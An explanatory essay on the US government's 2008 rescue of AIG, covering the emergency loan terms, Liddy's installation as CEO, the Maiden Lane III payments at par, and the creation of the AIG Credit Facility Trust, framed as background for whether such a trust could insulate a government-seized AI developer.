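# Government-installed leaders and trustees at AIG after 2008, and whether such a trust could shield a seized AI developer

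## How the government came to own most of AIG

In September 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the US government rescued the insurance company American International Group (AIG) from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. In return, the government took shares carrying almost 80 percent of the votes in the company, and it picked a new chief executive, Edward Liddy. From March 2009 to January 2011, three trustees held those shares in the AIG Credit Facility Trust (the Trust), which was meant to keep federal officials from voting them. Courts, legislators and scholars still disagree about how independent the trustees were. The same question would arise if a government took control of a company building the most advanced AI models and wanted to keep its decisions free of political influence.

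### What AIG did and how it ran out of cash

AIG sold life, property and casualty insurance around the world. GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), an audit by Congress's investigators, explains that state regulators oversaw AIG's American insurance subsidiaries, while the federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank. The Federal Reserve did not supervise AIG directly, so any power it later had over the company had to come from the loan and the shares.

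AIG's insurance subsidiaries were mostly sound, and its trouble came from two other lines of business. Judge Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, used evidence from a 37-day trial of a shareholders' lawsuit against the government to reconstruct AIG's decline. His legal conclusions are disputed, but his chronology rests largely on sworn testimony and on emails and minutes from the time.

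One of AIG's troubled businesses was selling credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a bond. The seller collects a regular fee and compensates the buyer if the bond defaults. AIG's Financial Products unit sold swaps on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of loans, including many mortgages. In mid-2007 its main swap portfolio covered $465 billion.

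AIG could lose cash before any CDO defaulted, because its contracts required it to hand over collateral whenever a CDO's market value fell far enough or a rating agency downgraded either the CDO or AIG itself. Falling house prices therefore led to immediate demands for cash, and a downgrade of AIG would bring more demands just when the company was least able to meet them. In 2005, AIG had stopped selling swaps on the CDOs most exposed to risky mortgages, but it kept the old contracts and had not hedged them.

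The other business was securities lending, in which AIG's insurers lent out bonds they owned, took cash as collateral, and invested the cash. A borrower could return the bond and ask for the money back within days, but AIG had put the money into mortgage securities with an average life of about five years. By September 2008, 84 percent of it was in subprime mortgages or in "Alt-A" mortgages, a slightly better grade of risky loan. The same mismatch exposes banks to runs, but AIG lacked a bank's usual access to the central bank.

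AIG's managers saw some of this coming. In May 2008 they raised $20 billion from investors, then the largest private capital raise ever. On 29 July the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, whether AIG could borrow there if it had to. Geithner thought it unlikely. AIG was an insurer rather than a bank, and he worried about moral hazard, the tendency of companies to take more risk when they expect a rescue.

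On Friday 12 September, Willumstad told Geithner that AIG needed between $13 billion and $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion by Sunday and at least $75 billion by Monday. AIG's share price had already fallen from $22.76 to $12.14 within the week.

### Why officials feared a bankruptcy

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. Lenders everywhere pulled back, and some of AIG's trading partners withheld payments or refused to deal with it even when it offered collateral. At Geithner's request, bankers from JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs spent that night trying to assemble a private loan. They gave up, mainly because potential lenders believed that AIG needed tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth. Wheeler, however, described AIG's problem as a severe shortage of cash in a company with thriving subsidiaries. Nobody could determine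 that weekend whether AIG was insolvent or only short of cash, which matters for judging the price the government later charged.

Officials feared for the banks on the other side of AIG's contracts. A chart available to them on 16 September listed nineteen large banks among the firms with significant exposure to AIG, including Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and UBS. If AIG defaulted, those banks would lose protection they were counting on, and investors would start guessing which of them would fail next. In his memoir, Geithner recalled warning that "you'll see default probabilities explode on all financial firms." Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, testified that the system could withstand Lehman's failure but that AIG's would be a real disaster.

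These recollections come from people defending a controversial decision, but the Federal Reserve Board (2008) gave similar reasons on the night of the rescue. It announced that a disorderly failure of AIG could make fragile markets worse, raise borrowing costs and weaken the economy. Its language was milder than that of the later recollections, as one would expect from a central bank trying to calm a panic.

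### The emergency loan and its price

The Federal Reserve made the loan under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2008, this section allowed a regional reserve bank to lend outside the banking system, even to a single company, if the Board of Governors in Washington found "unusual and exigent circumstances" and the borrower could not get adequate credit elsewhere. The Board had used it in March 2008 for the investment bank Bear Stearns. On 16 September, all five governors then in office voted to use it for AIG. Geithner gave AIG's directors about two hours to accept, and eleven of the twelve did.

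The two sides signed the Credit Agreement on 22 September, and AIG's *Form 8-K* (2008), a filing with the securities regulator, reproduces it. Interest on the two-year loan was 8.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark for the rates banks charged one another. The terms the governors approved set a floor of 3.5 percent for Libor, so AIG would pay at least 12 percent. AIG also owed 2 percent of the whole facility at signing, or $1.7 billion, and 8.5 percent a year on any money it left undrawn. It generally added interest and fees to the debt instead of paying them in cash. It pledged most of what it could as security, including its shares in many of its subsidiaries.

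By comparison, Wheeler found that institutions such as Citibank and Morgan Stanley were offered Federal Reserve credit at 3.25 to 3.5 percent. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, thought AIG's rate was closer to a loan shark's. Federal Reserve officials have responded that they modeled the terms on a draft the private bankers wrote before giving up. GAO concluded that the Federal Reserve designed its terms to be more onerous than private financing. Both accounts may be right if officials started from the bankers' draft and then made it harsher. Within weeks, rating agencies thought the terms were so heavy that they were hurting AIG, and officials restructured the loan in November.

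AIG's largest payment for the loan was a 79.9 percent stake in the company. Officials dropped an earlier plan for warrants (options to buy shares later) and took preferred shares with full voting rights instead. AIG could not cancel the stake by repaying the loan. Whether the Federal Reserve had the legal power to demand shares at all became the central issue in Wheeler's court.

The government's stake was set just under 80 percent because, at or above that level, accounting rules would probably have required the New York Fed to put AIG's assets and debts on its own books. The New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, a Yale case study of the Trust, reports that when the Treasury bought other AIG shares in November 2008 and received warrants for a further 2 percent of the company, the parties cut the original stake to about 77.9 percent to keep the total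 under 80. This did not limit the government's power, since 77.9 percent of the votes is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote.

### Control by votes and control by contract

Shareholders usually control a company indirectly. They elect its board of directors, normally once a year, and the board hires the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and approves the largest decisions. Someone with most of the votes can therefore choose the whole board and, through it, the chief executive. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and a majority shareholder who dislikes a decision generally has to persuade the directors or replace them.

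A lender has no vote in a company, but it can attach conditions to its loan. These usually protect repayment, for example by requiring the borrower to send in accounts and not sell its best assets. The more the borrower needs the next payment, the more the conditions resemble orders. The Credit Agreement defined control as the power to direct a company's management or policies, "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract or otherwise." It also stated that neither the New York Fed nor the Treasury would count as an affiliate of AIG, a label that would otherwise have applied to anyone who controlled the company.

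The conditions in the agreement that AIG filed were extensive:

- Each time AIG drew money, the New York Fed had to be reasonably satisfied "in all respects" with how the company was governed.
- AIG had to send a cash report by ten o'clock every Monday morning, with a forecast for the next 13 weeks. It also owed the lender daily risk reports and copies of the papers that went to its directors.
- The lender's staff and contractors could inspect AIG's records and question its directors, officers and employees, at AIG's expense.
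- Without the lender's consent AIG could not pay dividends, merge, or buy a substantial part of another company, and it could take on new debt only within set limits.
- AIG had to use all reasonable efforts to give the Trust a board of directors it found satisfactory, within ten days of the Trust's formation.

The last of these is a hybrid, since it used a loan contract to obtain what a majority shareholder would normally get by voting.

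Control through the loan and control through the shares also began and ended at different times. The New York Fed started lending on 16 September 2008, and Liddy was in charge within two days, but the Trust did not receive its shares until 4 March 2009. For more than five months, nobody could vote the government's stake, and officials' influence over AIG came from their position as its lender. Repaying the loan would end that influence but not the voting rights attached to the shares. A trust that holds shares can keep officials from controlling the votes, but it has no obvious effect on what they can demand under a loan.

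### What a trust is

A trust separates the person who manages property from the person who benefits from it. The settlor creates the trust and writes its terms. The trustee becomes the property's legal owner and makes decisions about it, while the beneficiary is entitled to the proceeds. Because the trustee manages the property for someone else, the law imposes a fiduciary duty to be loyal to the beneficiary, act with care, and set aside personal interests. For example, a parent might leave money with a family friend to manage for a child.

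The New York Fed acted as settlor of the AIG trust, writing its terms and choosing the trustees in consultation with the Treasury, although the shares came from AIG. The Treasury was the sole beneficiary, and any money from the shares would go into the government's general account. Treasury officials could not vote the shares, but the trustees had to consider the Treasury's interests when voting them. Wheeler found that the trustees believed they owed their duties to the Treasury and not to AIG's other shareholders.

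### The three public bodies

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors authorized the loan, and only the Board could revoke the Trust. It said the loan was meant to prevent a disorderly collapse. The Board also discussed moral hazard before approving the rescue, which helps explain why it did not want generous terms.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which made the loan, wanted AIG to survive long enough to sell businesses in an orderly way and repay it. The bank's *Statement by the FRBNY Regarding AIG Transaction* (2008) presented the stake as one of several features meant to protect and compensate taxpayers, who would gain if the loan gave AIG time to recover.

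The Treasury, unlike the other two, is a department of the executive branch under the president. It supported the rescue, and Paulson found Liddy to run AIG, but in September 2008 it had no money from Congress to buy AIG shares. Congress provided the money in October by creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury then invested in AIG directly, while remaining the beneficiary of the shares that the Trust would hold. Its financial interest was in the eventual sale price of all those shares.

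These aims overlapped but were not identical. Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, later testified that "the owner and the lender don't always have the same interest." A lender may be happy with a quick sale of a good subsidiary if the cash repays the loan, while an owner would rather wait for a better price.

### From rescue to exit, 2008 to 2012

The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* puts the support committed specifically to AIG at about $182.3 billion, of which at most $141.8 billion was outstanding at any one time. The government got it all back with a further $22.7 billion. The U.S. Department of the Treasury attributes $17.7 billion of that gain to the Federal Reserve and $5.0 billion to itself. The main dates, as Wheeler, GAO and the New Bagehot Project give them, were these:

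- 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy.
- 16 September 2008: The Board of Governors authorizes the $85 billion loan, and AIG's directors accept it.
- 18 September 2008: Liddy takes over as chief executive.
- 22 September 2008: AIG and the New York Fed sign the Credit Agreement.
- October 2008: The Federal Reserve adds a facility of up to $37.8 billion for AIG's securities lending.
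- November 2008: The Treasury buys $40 billion of AIG preferred shares with TARP money.
- 16 January 2009: The New York Fed and the three trustees sign the trust agreement.
- 4 March 2009: AIG issues the voting shares to the Trust.
- April 2009: The Treasury commits up to $29.8 billion more.
- June 2009: The Trust votes at AIG's annual shareholder meeting.
- 30 September 2010: AIG and the government agree on a plan for repayment and exit.
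- 14 January 2011: AIG repays the New York Fed. The Trust converts its stake into about 563 million common shares, hands them to the Treasury and dissolves, leaving the Treasury with about 92 percent of the company.
- 11 December 2012: The Treasury agrees to sell its last 234 million common shares, at $32.50 each.

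## Replacing the chief executive and supervising AIG as its lender

Federal officials took charge of AIG before the government held any of its shares and before anyone had signed the Credit Agreement. They began by replacing the chief executive. Over the next two months the New York Fed supervised the company closely and settled its most expensive contracts.

### Three days in September

By early afternoon on Tuesday 16 September, the Board of Governors had approved the rescue, and lawyers were circulating a summary of its terms stamped 1:44 p.m. Geithner telephoned Willumstad that afternoon and, by his own later account, told him that AIG would soon receive terms it would not like and that "you are not going to be running the company."

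Willumstad had become chief executive only that summer, years after AIG wrote its most troubled swaps. Geithner described removing managers as a general policy, along with making shareholders bear losses in proportion to their firm's mistakes. The policy fits his worry about moral hazard, since managers at other firms have less reason to count on a rescue if it would cost them their jobs.

The Treasury found Willumstad's successor. Paulson recalled that officials had less than a day to do it, and that he asked Ken Wilson, a Treasury adviser, to "drop everything and help." Within three hours Wilson had settled on Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate. Paulson telephoned Liddy and immediately offered him the job. Wheeler found that the government had removed and replaced Willumstad before any discussion with AIG's board.

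The directors met at about 5 p.m. Their lawyer, Richard Beattie, went through the main points of the loan, and Willumstad told them that his departure was one of the conditions. After they voted to accept, Willumstad signed a signature page with nothing attached. AIG faxed the page to the New York Fed at 8:44 p.m., and the final version of the terms went out seven minutes later. At 9:15, Federal Reserve staff briefed reporters. According to a *New York Times* message from that night, the staff did not want the press to write that the government would control AIG, although it would name new managers and could veto important decisions.

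On Wednesday morning Liddy met AIG's senior managers with Sarah Dahlgren, the New York Fed official Geithner had put in charge of the company. Dahlgren remembered the managers as shell-shocked and at times terrified. She told a group of executives that day that the New York Fed had arrived and "you're going to cooperate." She testified that Liddy was clearly in charge of the morning meeting, though at his request she had prepared notes on what he should focus on in his first conversations with the company.

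AIG's board formally elected Liddy chairman and chief executive on Thursday 18 September. Beattie told the directors that these were "uncharted waters for any board," and that they had already accepted Liddy when they accepted the money and were now carrying out that agreement. Paulson testified that he had assumed they would approve. The directors were in a poor position to refuse because, until the Credit Agreement was ready, AIG was borrowing on demand notes, which the lender can call in at any time.

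According to ThinkAdvisor, AIG said in a securities filing that its board had elected Liddy, that Willumstad had resigned as chairman and director, and that his employment as chief executive had ended "without cause," a contractual term meaning that AIG did not accuse him of misconduct. The filing described the legal steps correctly but left out the people who had made the decision.

### Who chose Liddy, and the complaint about Goldman Sachs

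The Federal Reserve made a new chief executive a condition of the loan, but Treasury officials chose Liddy. Dahlgren learned his name from one of them, Dan Jester. Accounts of the rescue often credit the Federal Reserve with the choice instead. The trade publication PropertyCasualty360, for example, reported at the time that his appointment was among the changes the Federal Reserve Board had ordered.

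The Federal Reserve had all the leverage because it was lending the money. The Treasury had no contract with AIG and had not invested in it, yet the Treasury secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, chose who would run the company. Any arrangement meant to keep politicians away from a rescued company's shares would not have prevented this, because nobody used shares to make the decision.

Liddy was a plausible choice because AIG planned to repay the loan by selling subsidiaries, and it needed someone who understood insurance and could break up a conglomerate. According to Insurance Journal's *AIG Elects Liddy as CEO*, he was 62, had been Allstate's chief executive from 1999 to 2006 and its second-in-command before that, and had led its stock market flotation and its separation from the retailer Sears in 1995. He had much less background in the derivatives that had brought AIG down.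 AIG had not set his pay when it announced the appointment, and he later worked for a salary of $1 a year.

Liddy also had a conflict of interest. He had been a director of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which was one of the largest buyers of AIG's swaps and stood to gain if AIG paid in full. Paulson had run Goldman before joining the government, and Wilson had worked there too. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report from the body Congress created to oversee TARP, objected more broadly that people from a small circle of banks, law firms and regulators kept reappearing in the rescue in different roles. The lawyers for the banks attempting a private loan, for instance, became the Federal Reserve's lawyers "within a matter of minutes." Morgan Stanley, which advised the New York Fed on AIG, was itself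 on the list of banks with significant exposure to the company.

Liddy did not decide what Goldman received, which is the best answer to the complaint about him. The New York Fed took those negotiations away from AIG and set the price itself, as described below. That clears him of favoring Goldman in the largest transaction between the two companies, but only because he had so little power over it. He was also not simply compliant. Dahlgren testified that Liddy objected to the size of the government's stake in the days before AIG signed the Credit Agreement, and Liddy testified that he was told the terms would not change.

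### The monitoring team

When Geithner assigned Dahlgren to AIG, he told her that the New York Fed was going to make the company a loan and that "you are going to run it." He might have meant the loan or the company. Dahlgren's first list of tasks was for "taking control of AIG," which suggests she thought he meant the company.

She spent part of every day at AIG in the early months, and some of her colleagues spent much of their time at the Financial Products unit in Connecticut. Estimates of the team's size range from about 15 people, counting only officials based at the company, to hundreds, counting outside advisers as well. Dahlgren gave the larger figure in court, and advisers made up most of it. The accountants Ernst & Young supplied more than 100 people, and about 100 at Morgan Stanley worked on AIG at some point. Davis Polk & Wardwell, the New York Fed's law firm, supplied 10 to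 20 lawyers, and the asset manager BlackRock valued AIG's holdings. AIG had to pay for all these advisers, and Geithner testified that there was no budget for them.

New York Fed staff also attended AIG's board meetings as non-voting observers. In an email on the day of the rescue, Davis Polk reported that the Federal Reserve wanted every director to resign, and in another four days later, it mentioned a plan to "insert our own people." On 19 October, Dahlgren sent Geithner her recommendations for new directors and told him that a current director, Morris Offit, was ready to resign when Liddy asked.

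The Credit Agreement gave the team more leverage. Of its many conditions, probably the most powerful in practice let the New York Fed withhold money if it was not satisfied with AIG's governance. AIG had drawn about $61 billion of its $85 billion by early November and expected to need more, so its managers had to keep the lender satisfied week by week.

AIG's directors had little chance to bargain over these conditions. They approved the agreement on the night of 21 September from a summary of its terms. At 9:37 p.m. the next day, Davis Polk sent out a draft with a new clause that committed AIG to help replace those directors, by requiring it to work toward a board that the Trust found satisfactory. The firm asked everyone to sign off within the hour.

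A company this dependent on its lender may ask permission even when the contract does not require it. In late 2008, while AIG was settling a small shareholder lawsuit, its lawyers proposed paying $175,000 toward the other side's legal fees, "unless the Fed objects." A Davis Polk lawyer said she could not recall AIG asking for approval of such a settlement before. Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, had no objection. The sum was trivial for AIG, and there is no sign that the New York Fed had asked to review it.

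### Paying the swap counterparties in full

AIG's handling of its credit default swaps that autumn shows most clearly who was making its decisions. The company was still sending collateral to its counterparties, the banks on the other side of the contracts, and had tried and failed to persuade them to cancel the swaps in exchange for cash. On 31 October Elias Habayeb, the finance chief of Financial Products, told a colleague that the New York Fed had instructed him to "stand down on all discussions with counterparties."

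The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010) uses emails and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Staff working for Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, wrote it as a case against the New York Fed. Its commentary is hostile throughout, but it quotes many of the bank's own documents. Baxter (2010) gives the opposing account in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*, his testimony to the same committee two days later. The two accounts agree on most of the events.

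Officials considered three plans:

- The New York Fed could guarantee AIG's swaps, and the banks would stop asking for collateral. Officials rejected this because they believed the law did not allow such a guarantee, and because taxpayers would have carried the risk of further losses without sharing in any recovery.
- A new company could buy the CDOs with money from the New York Fed, AIG and the banks, with the banks taking losses before the New York Fed did. Officials thought this would take too long to negotiate with each bank.
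- A new company could buy the CDOs outright, and the banks would cancel the swaps.

The New York Fed chose the third plan on 3 November and created a company called Maiden Lane III. On 6 November AIG asked the New York Fed to speak to the banks. This made the talks look as if AIG had requested them, although the New York Fed had stopped AIG's own negotiations six days earlier.

The talks lasted two days. New York Fed staff asked the eight largest counterparties to accept a discount, and their talking points stressed that any concession was voluntary. The Swiss bank UBS offered 2 percent if the other seven did the same, but they refused. On the evening of 7 November Geithner agreed to stop asking, and the next day the New York Fed told AIG that the banks would receive par, the full face value of the CDOs. Baxter later told Issa's staff, "I don't know why we even bothered to ask." A 2 percent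 discount on all the CDOs the company eventually bought would have saved about $1.2 billion.

The first purchases show how payment at par worked. Maiden Lane III bought CDOs with a face value of about $46.1 billion on 25 November, AIG reported in a securities filing of 2 December. The banks received about $20.1 billion in cash, of which the New York Fed lent $15.1 billion and AIG put in $5 billion. They also kept about $25.9 billion in collateral that AIG had already given them, for a total of $46 billion. By the end of the year, Maiden Lane III had bought CDOs with a face value of $62.1 billion, and the banks had received $27.1 billion in cash and kept $35 billion in collateral.

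AIG would lose its $5 billion before the New York Fed lost anything, and would get a third of any profit. But AIG had no control over Maiden Lane III, which the New York Fed managed. AIG also gave up its right to sue the banks over the swaps, including for fraud.

### The reasons for paying par, and the objections

Baxter's first reason was that a modest discount was not worth the risk of missing a deadline. AIG was due to announce a quarterly loss of about $25 billion on 10 November, and the rating agencies had warned that they would downgrade it unless it announced a solution the same day. A downgrade might have bankrupted the company.

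He also argued that the New York Fed had no bargaining leverage. A troubled company can usually threaten to go bankrupt and pay its creditors less. The government had just spent tens of billions of dollars to prevent AIG's bankruptcy, so no bank would have believed the threat, and making it might have alarmed the rating agencies. The banks were also well protected already, because the CDOs' market value of about $29.6 billion plus the $35 billion in collateral came to slightly more than face value.

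That last point is weaker than it looks, because the market value was an estimate made during a panic and the CDOs could have lost much more if AIG had failed. Maiden Lane III gave the banks cash for assets that few people wanted to buy, and some officials saw this as an advantage of the plan. On 22 October a New York Fed official, Margaret McConnell, told Geithner in an email that Board of Governors staff thought the plan would remove "considerably more uncertainty for the firms." But Geithner and Baxter told investigators that the counterparties' financial condition had not been a relevant factor. The email shows that at least some officials had noticed that the plan would help the banks, but it does not prove that they designed it for that purpose.

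Baxter objected most strongly to the suggestion that the Federal Reserve should have used its powers as a bank regulator to force a discount. He called this an abuse of authority, and pointed out that it would have hurt the American banks the Federal Reserve supervised while foreign banks collected the full amount. This is a good argument against threats, but it does not explain why officials asked so gently for a discount. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that in 1998 the Federal Reserve had pressed private firms to rescue the investment fund Long-Term Capital Management and had lent no public money itself. Geithner told the panel that he thought it inappropriate for a central banker to push firms into deals they did not want.

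SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (2009), an audit by the special inspector general who oversaw TARP, had already examined the payments. O'Hara (2009), in *TARP Watchdog*, reported the audit's finding that the New York Fed had made only "limited efforts to negotiate concessions." Members of at least three congressional committees made similar criticisms, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010).

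In the Congressional Oversight Panel's view, the government had substantial leverage in September and chose not to use it, because it could have lent to AIG only on condition that the banks accept discounts. Baxter's argument about empty threats doesn't apply here, since it concerns only the period after the rescue. But this would have been a lot to expect of officials who had a day or two to prevent a collapse, and the panel conceded that an attempt to share the losses might have failed.

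Maiden Lane III eventually made money. It had repaid the New York Fed's loan by June 2012, according to AIG's filings and court evidence, and Wheeler put the government's net gain at about $6.6 billion. Issa's staff had called the idea of a profit "ludicrous," but they counted the $35 billion in collateral as part of the cost, which the official figure does not. The gain shows that the New York Fed made a sound loan, but not whether AIG could have paid the banks less.

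### The dispute over disclosure

AIG had agreed in September to send its draft securities filings, press releases and other significant announcements to Davis Polk for review. This let the New York Fed influence what AIG told shareholders about the New York Fed's decisions.

On 11 November Alejandro LaTorre, an assistant vice president at the New York Fed, deleted a sentence about the price from a draft request for banking services. He wrote to colleagues that "we do not want to disclose that the concession is at par" unless it became absolutely necessary. Lawyers at Davis Polk edited one of AIG's draft filings in December, crossing out a sentence that said the banks had received 100 percent of par value.

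Baxter replied that the sentence was slightly inaccurate. The same filing gave the face value of the latest CDOs as $16 billion, the cash payment as $6.7 billion and the surrendered collateral as $9.2 billion, so anyone could add the last two figures and see that the banks had received $15.9 billion. He added that newspapers and analysts had already reported payment at par. So the public was not deceived about the price for long, if at all. But LaTorre's email, though it concerned a different document, makes it hard to accept that accuracy was the only motive.

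The names of the banks stayed secret for longer. They were listed in an attachment to the Maiden Lane III contract, and AIG left the attachment out of its filings. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company disclosures, asked for the attachment, the New York Fed proposed that SEC staff read it at the Federal Reserve, so that the public could not request a copy. The SEC insisted on receiving a copy but kept it in an area reserved for national security files. AIG published the names in March 2009, after senators complained.

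Baxter said that AIG had also wanted secrecy, because it feared that customers would leave if the government exposed their dealings. His claim is weaker for March, when AIG's lawyers drafted a letter offering to publish the whole attachment but never sent it. AIG released only the banks' names and the total paid to each. Baxter had a reasonable explanation for withholding the rest, since traders who knew exactly which CDOs Maiden Lane III owned could have used that information against it when it sold them. But he conceded to Issa's staff that the harm feared from releasing the names had not occurred.

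He also argued that companies routinely show each other draft filings about a shared transaction. That is true of Maiden Lane III, but the reviews also covered other matters. On 17 November 2008, AIG sent Davis Polk a draft announcement of a pay package for its finance chief, David Herzog, shortly before Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, were due to testify in Congress. Marshall Huebner, a Davis Polk partner, asked Baxter whether they could get the package "unagreed to." AIG never made the filing. Issa's staff inferred that the New York Fed had forced AIG to drop the package, which is likely but not certain. Either way, Huebner's stated worry was the timing of a congressional hearing, which has no obvious connection to repaying the loan.

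### The defense that any large lender would do the same

William Dudley, who succeeded Geithner as president of the New York Fed, made the fullest case that the bank had acted as an ordinary creditor. Dudley (2009), in *Oversight of the Federal Government's Intervention at American International Group*, told Congress that the loan conditions were meant to secure repayment and "do not create an ability to manage AIG." He said the New York Fed could not have run a business with more than 110,000 employees in over 130 countries. Liddy was responsible for daily decisions under the supervision of AIG's board. As an example of restraint, Dudley cited the retention payments to Financial Products staff, which the New York Fed disliked but did not try to overrule.

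Much of this is persuasive. Lenders commonly demand collateral, regular reports and limits on new debt, and a lender that had committed $85 billion to a failing company would have been careless not to watch it closely. In 2009, GAO listed "certain controls over management" among the steps officials had taken to protect the government's interest. Lenders sometimes even demand a new chief executive when a company is close to bankruptcy.

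But several officials described their position differently. Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, said in September 2008 that the Fed was "definitely acting like we own the company." Bernanke told Congress in the same week as Dudley's testimony that AIG was "effectively under our control." Wheeler later relied on such statements in his ruling.

The counterparty payments are the hardest fact to reconcile with Dudley's account. A lender concerned only with repayment would want its borrower to pay other creditors as little as possible. The New York Fed also wanted to prevent a panic, and Dudley told Congress that honoring all of AIG's contracts had averted a systemic crisis. That may well have been the right policy for a central bank. AIG's managers might even have accepted the same price to avoid a downgrade, but the New York Fed made the decision for them.

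The Trust played no part in this. The banks already had their money when the Trust received its shares. The monitoring team was still working, and because the trustees did not attend AIG's board meetings, they got their information about the company through the New York Fed.

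## The trust agreement and what it allowed

When officials demanded almost 80 percent of AIG in September 2008, they had not settled which part of the government could own the stake. Within days Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, proposed putting the shares in a trust. The New York Fed and its lawyers then spent four months working out how much freedom the trustees would have. They gave the trustees wide discretion over ordinary votes but kept several ways for the New York Fed to watch, restrain or replace them.

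### Why officials wanted a trust

In a 2010 interview, Baxter recalled that the shares on the list of loan terms had raised a "problem of legal ownership and the conflict." Officials could have dropped the shares, but he wanted taxpayers to benefit if AIG recovered.

Neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury was confident that it could own the shares. Section 13(3) did not mention shares. On 23 October 2008, according to Wheeler, Baxter wrote to Alvarez, his counterpart at the Board of Governors, that "we agree that there is no power" to hold AIG stock. Congress had not given the Treasury money for AIG shares, and the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to payments that Congress has not funded. The New Bagehot Project reports that the Federal Reserve considered giving the shares to the Treasury, but Treasury officials thought they could accept them only through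 a trust.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 was another obstacle, because it bars a government body from taking control of a company, and so making it an arm of the government, without Congress's express approval. If three private citizens were the legal owners of the shares, officials could argue that no government body had acquired AIG. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that officials chose a trust partly to avoid breaking this law.

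The lawyers later sounded less certain. Alvarez told Yale researchers in 2018 that there was "a good argument" that the Federal Reserve could have held the shares itself, but that it had policy reasons for avoiding the question. Baxter testified that a flat denial of the power did not match his views, and that he did not remember making one. The 2008 emails are probably better evidence of what the lawyers believed then, because nobody was suing them yet. The emails also show that the lawyers disagreed about whether a trust would help. On 21 September Alvarez warned Baxter that owning the stock would not work for the Federal Reserve, "trust or no trust."

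Within weeks, TARP gave the Treasury a legal basis for holding AIG shares, but the New York Fed still went ahead with the Trust in January 2009. The Credit Agreement had already promised the stock to a trust, which may partly explain the decision, but officials also had reasons that did not depend on their legal powers.

Those reasons concerned conflicts of interest. Alvarez testified that an owner's interests differ from a lender's. He also worried that AIG's competitors might suspect the Federal Reserve of using its confidential information about many financial firms to help a company it owned. He did not want the Fed to be responsible for AIG's business decisions, and he feared the accounting consequences of ownership, which would have doubled the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. The trustees gave Congress a similar explanation in *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust*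 (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009), saying they understood that officials wanted experienced people who could act without the conflicts that the New York Fed or the Treasury would face.

A trust that only put somebody else's name on the share certificates might have solved the legal problem, but removing the conflict of interest required trustees who could vote in ways the New York Fed disliked.

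Baxter had few precedents to work from. He said the closest dated from 1991, when bank regulators used a trust to separate First American, an American banking company, from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had secretly controlled it. That trust kept a disgraced owner away from a company the government wanted to sell, whereas the AIG trust had to keep the government itself at a distance, under rules the government was writing.

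### From warrants to voting shares

The terms that the Board of Governors approved on 16 September had instead called for warrants, which would carry no votes until the government exercised them and paid for the shares. Expert witnesses for the shareholders later put the price at about $30 billion, for 12 billion shares at $2.50 each. AIG's charter allowed only 5 billion common shares, so its existing shareholders would first have had to approve more.

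Officials did not want to depend on that approval. A Davis Polk email of 17 September described avoiding a shareholder vote "we don't control" as a primary goal. Baxter asked the firm for ways to keep the New York Fed and the Treasury from directly owning a majority of the votes, and it came back with two proposals:

- Option A combined preferred shares that had limited voting rights with warrants that only a later private buyer could exercise.
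- Option B gave preferred shares with full voting rights to an independent trust.

The government settled on Option B in a conference call at noon on 21 September. AIG received the new terms at 6:31 that evening, shortly before its directors met to approve them. Liddy testified that AIG's managers had clearly expected warrants with no vote.

AIG could issue preferred shares without a shareholder vote because its charter already permitted 6 million of them. The directors could issue 100,000 and give them almost 80 percent of the company's votes. The Trust eventually paid $500,000 for these shares and could vote them without exercising anything first. In November a Davis Polk lawyer wrote with satisfaction that the firm had found a structure that let the Trust "gain control of the company without a shareholder vote."

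Officials disputed the charge that they had evaded AIG's owners. John Brandow, a Davis Polk partner, testified that the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, gave shareholders no right to vote on the transaction. The New York Stock Exchange normally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues such a large stake, but it makes an exception when the delay would endanger the company. AIG's audit committee had invoked that exception for the warrants on the night of the rescue.

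Officials could not wait for a vote on the stake in an emergency, but the emergency did not require the stake to carry votes at once. The New York Fed could have made the same loan just as quickly under Option A. That option would also have been a simpler way to keep officials out of AIG's elections, because the government's shares would have carried little voting power. However, the old shareholders would then have kept choosing the board of a company that depended on public money. They had already lost most of their investment, so they had less reason than the government to be careful with what was left.

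The Board of Governors never voted on the change. Bernanke testified that nobody presented the trust to the governors for approval.

### The trustees and their question about independence

The New York Fed approached candidates in the autumn of 2008 and announced its choices on 16 January 2009. The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Establishment of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (2009) called them "three independent trustees." All of them had worked with or for the Federal Reserve:

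- Jill Considine had run the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles securities trades, and had recently finished a six-year term on the New York Fed's own board of directors. She was also a former New York banking commissioner, as ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Names Trustees For AIG* (2009) noted.
- Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, until 2000. He then chaired Barclays Americas, part of the British bank Barclays, until 2008.
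- Douglas Foshee was chief executive of El Paso Corporation, a pipeline company. While he was a trustee, he also chaired the board of the Houston branch of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

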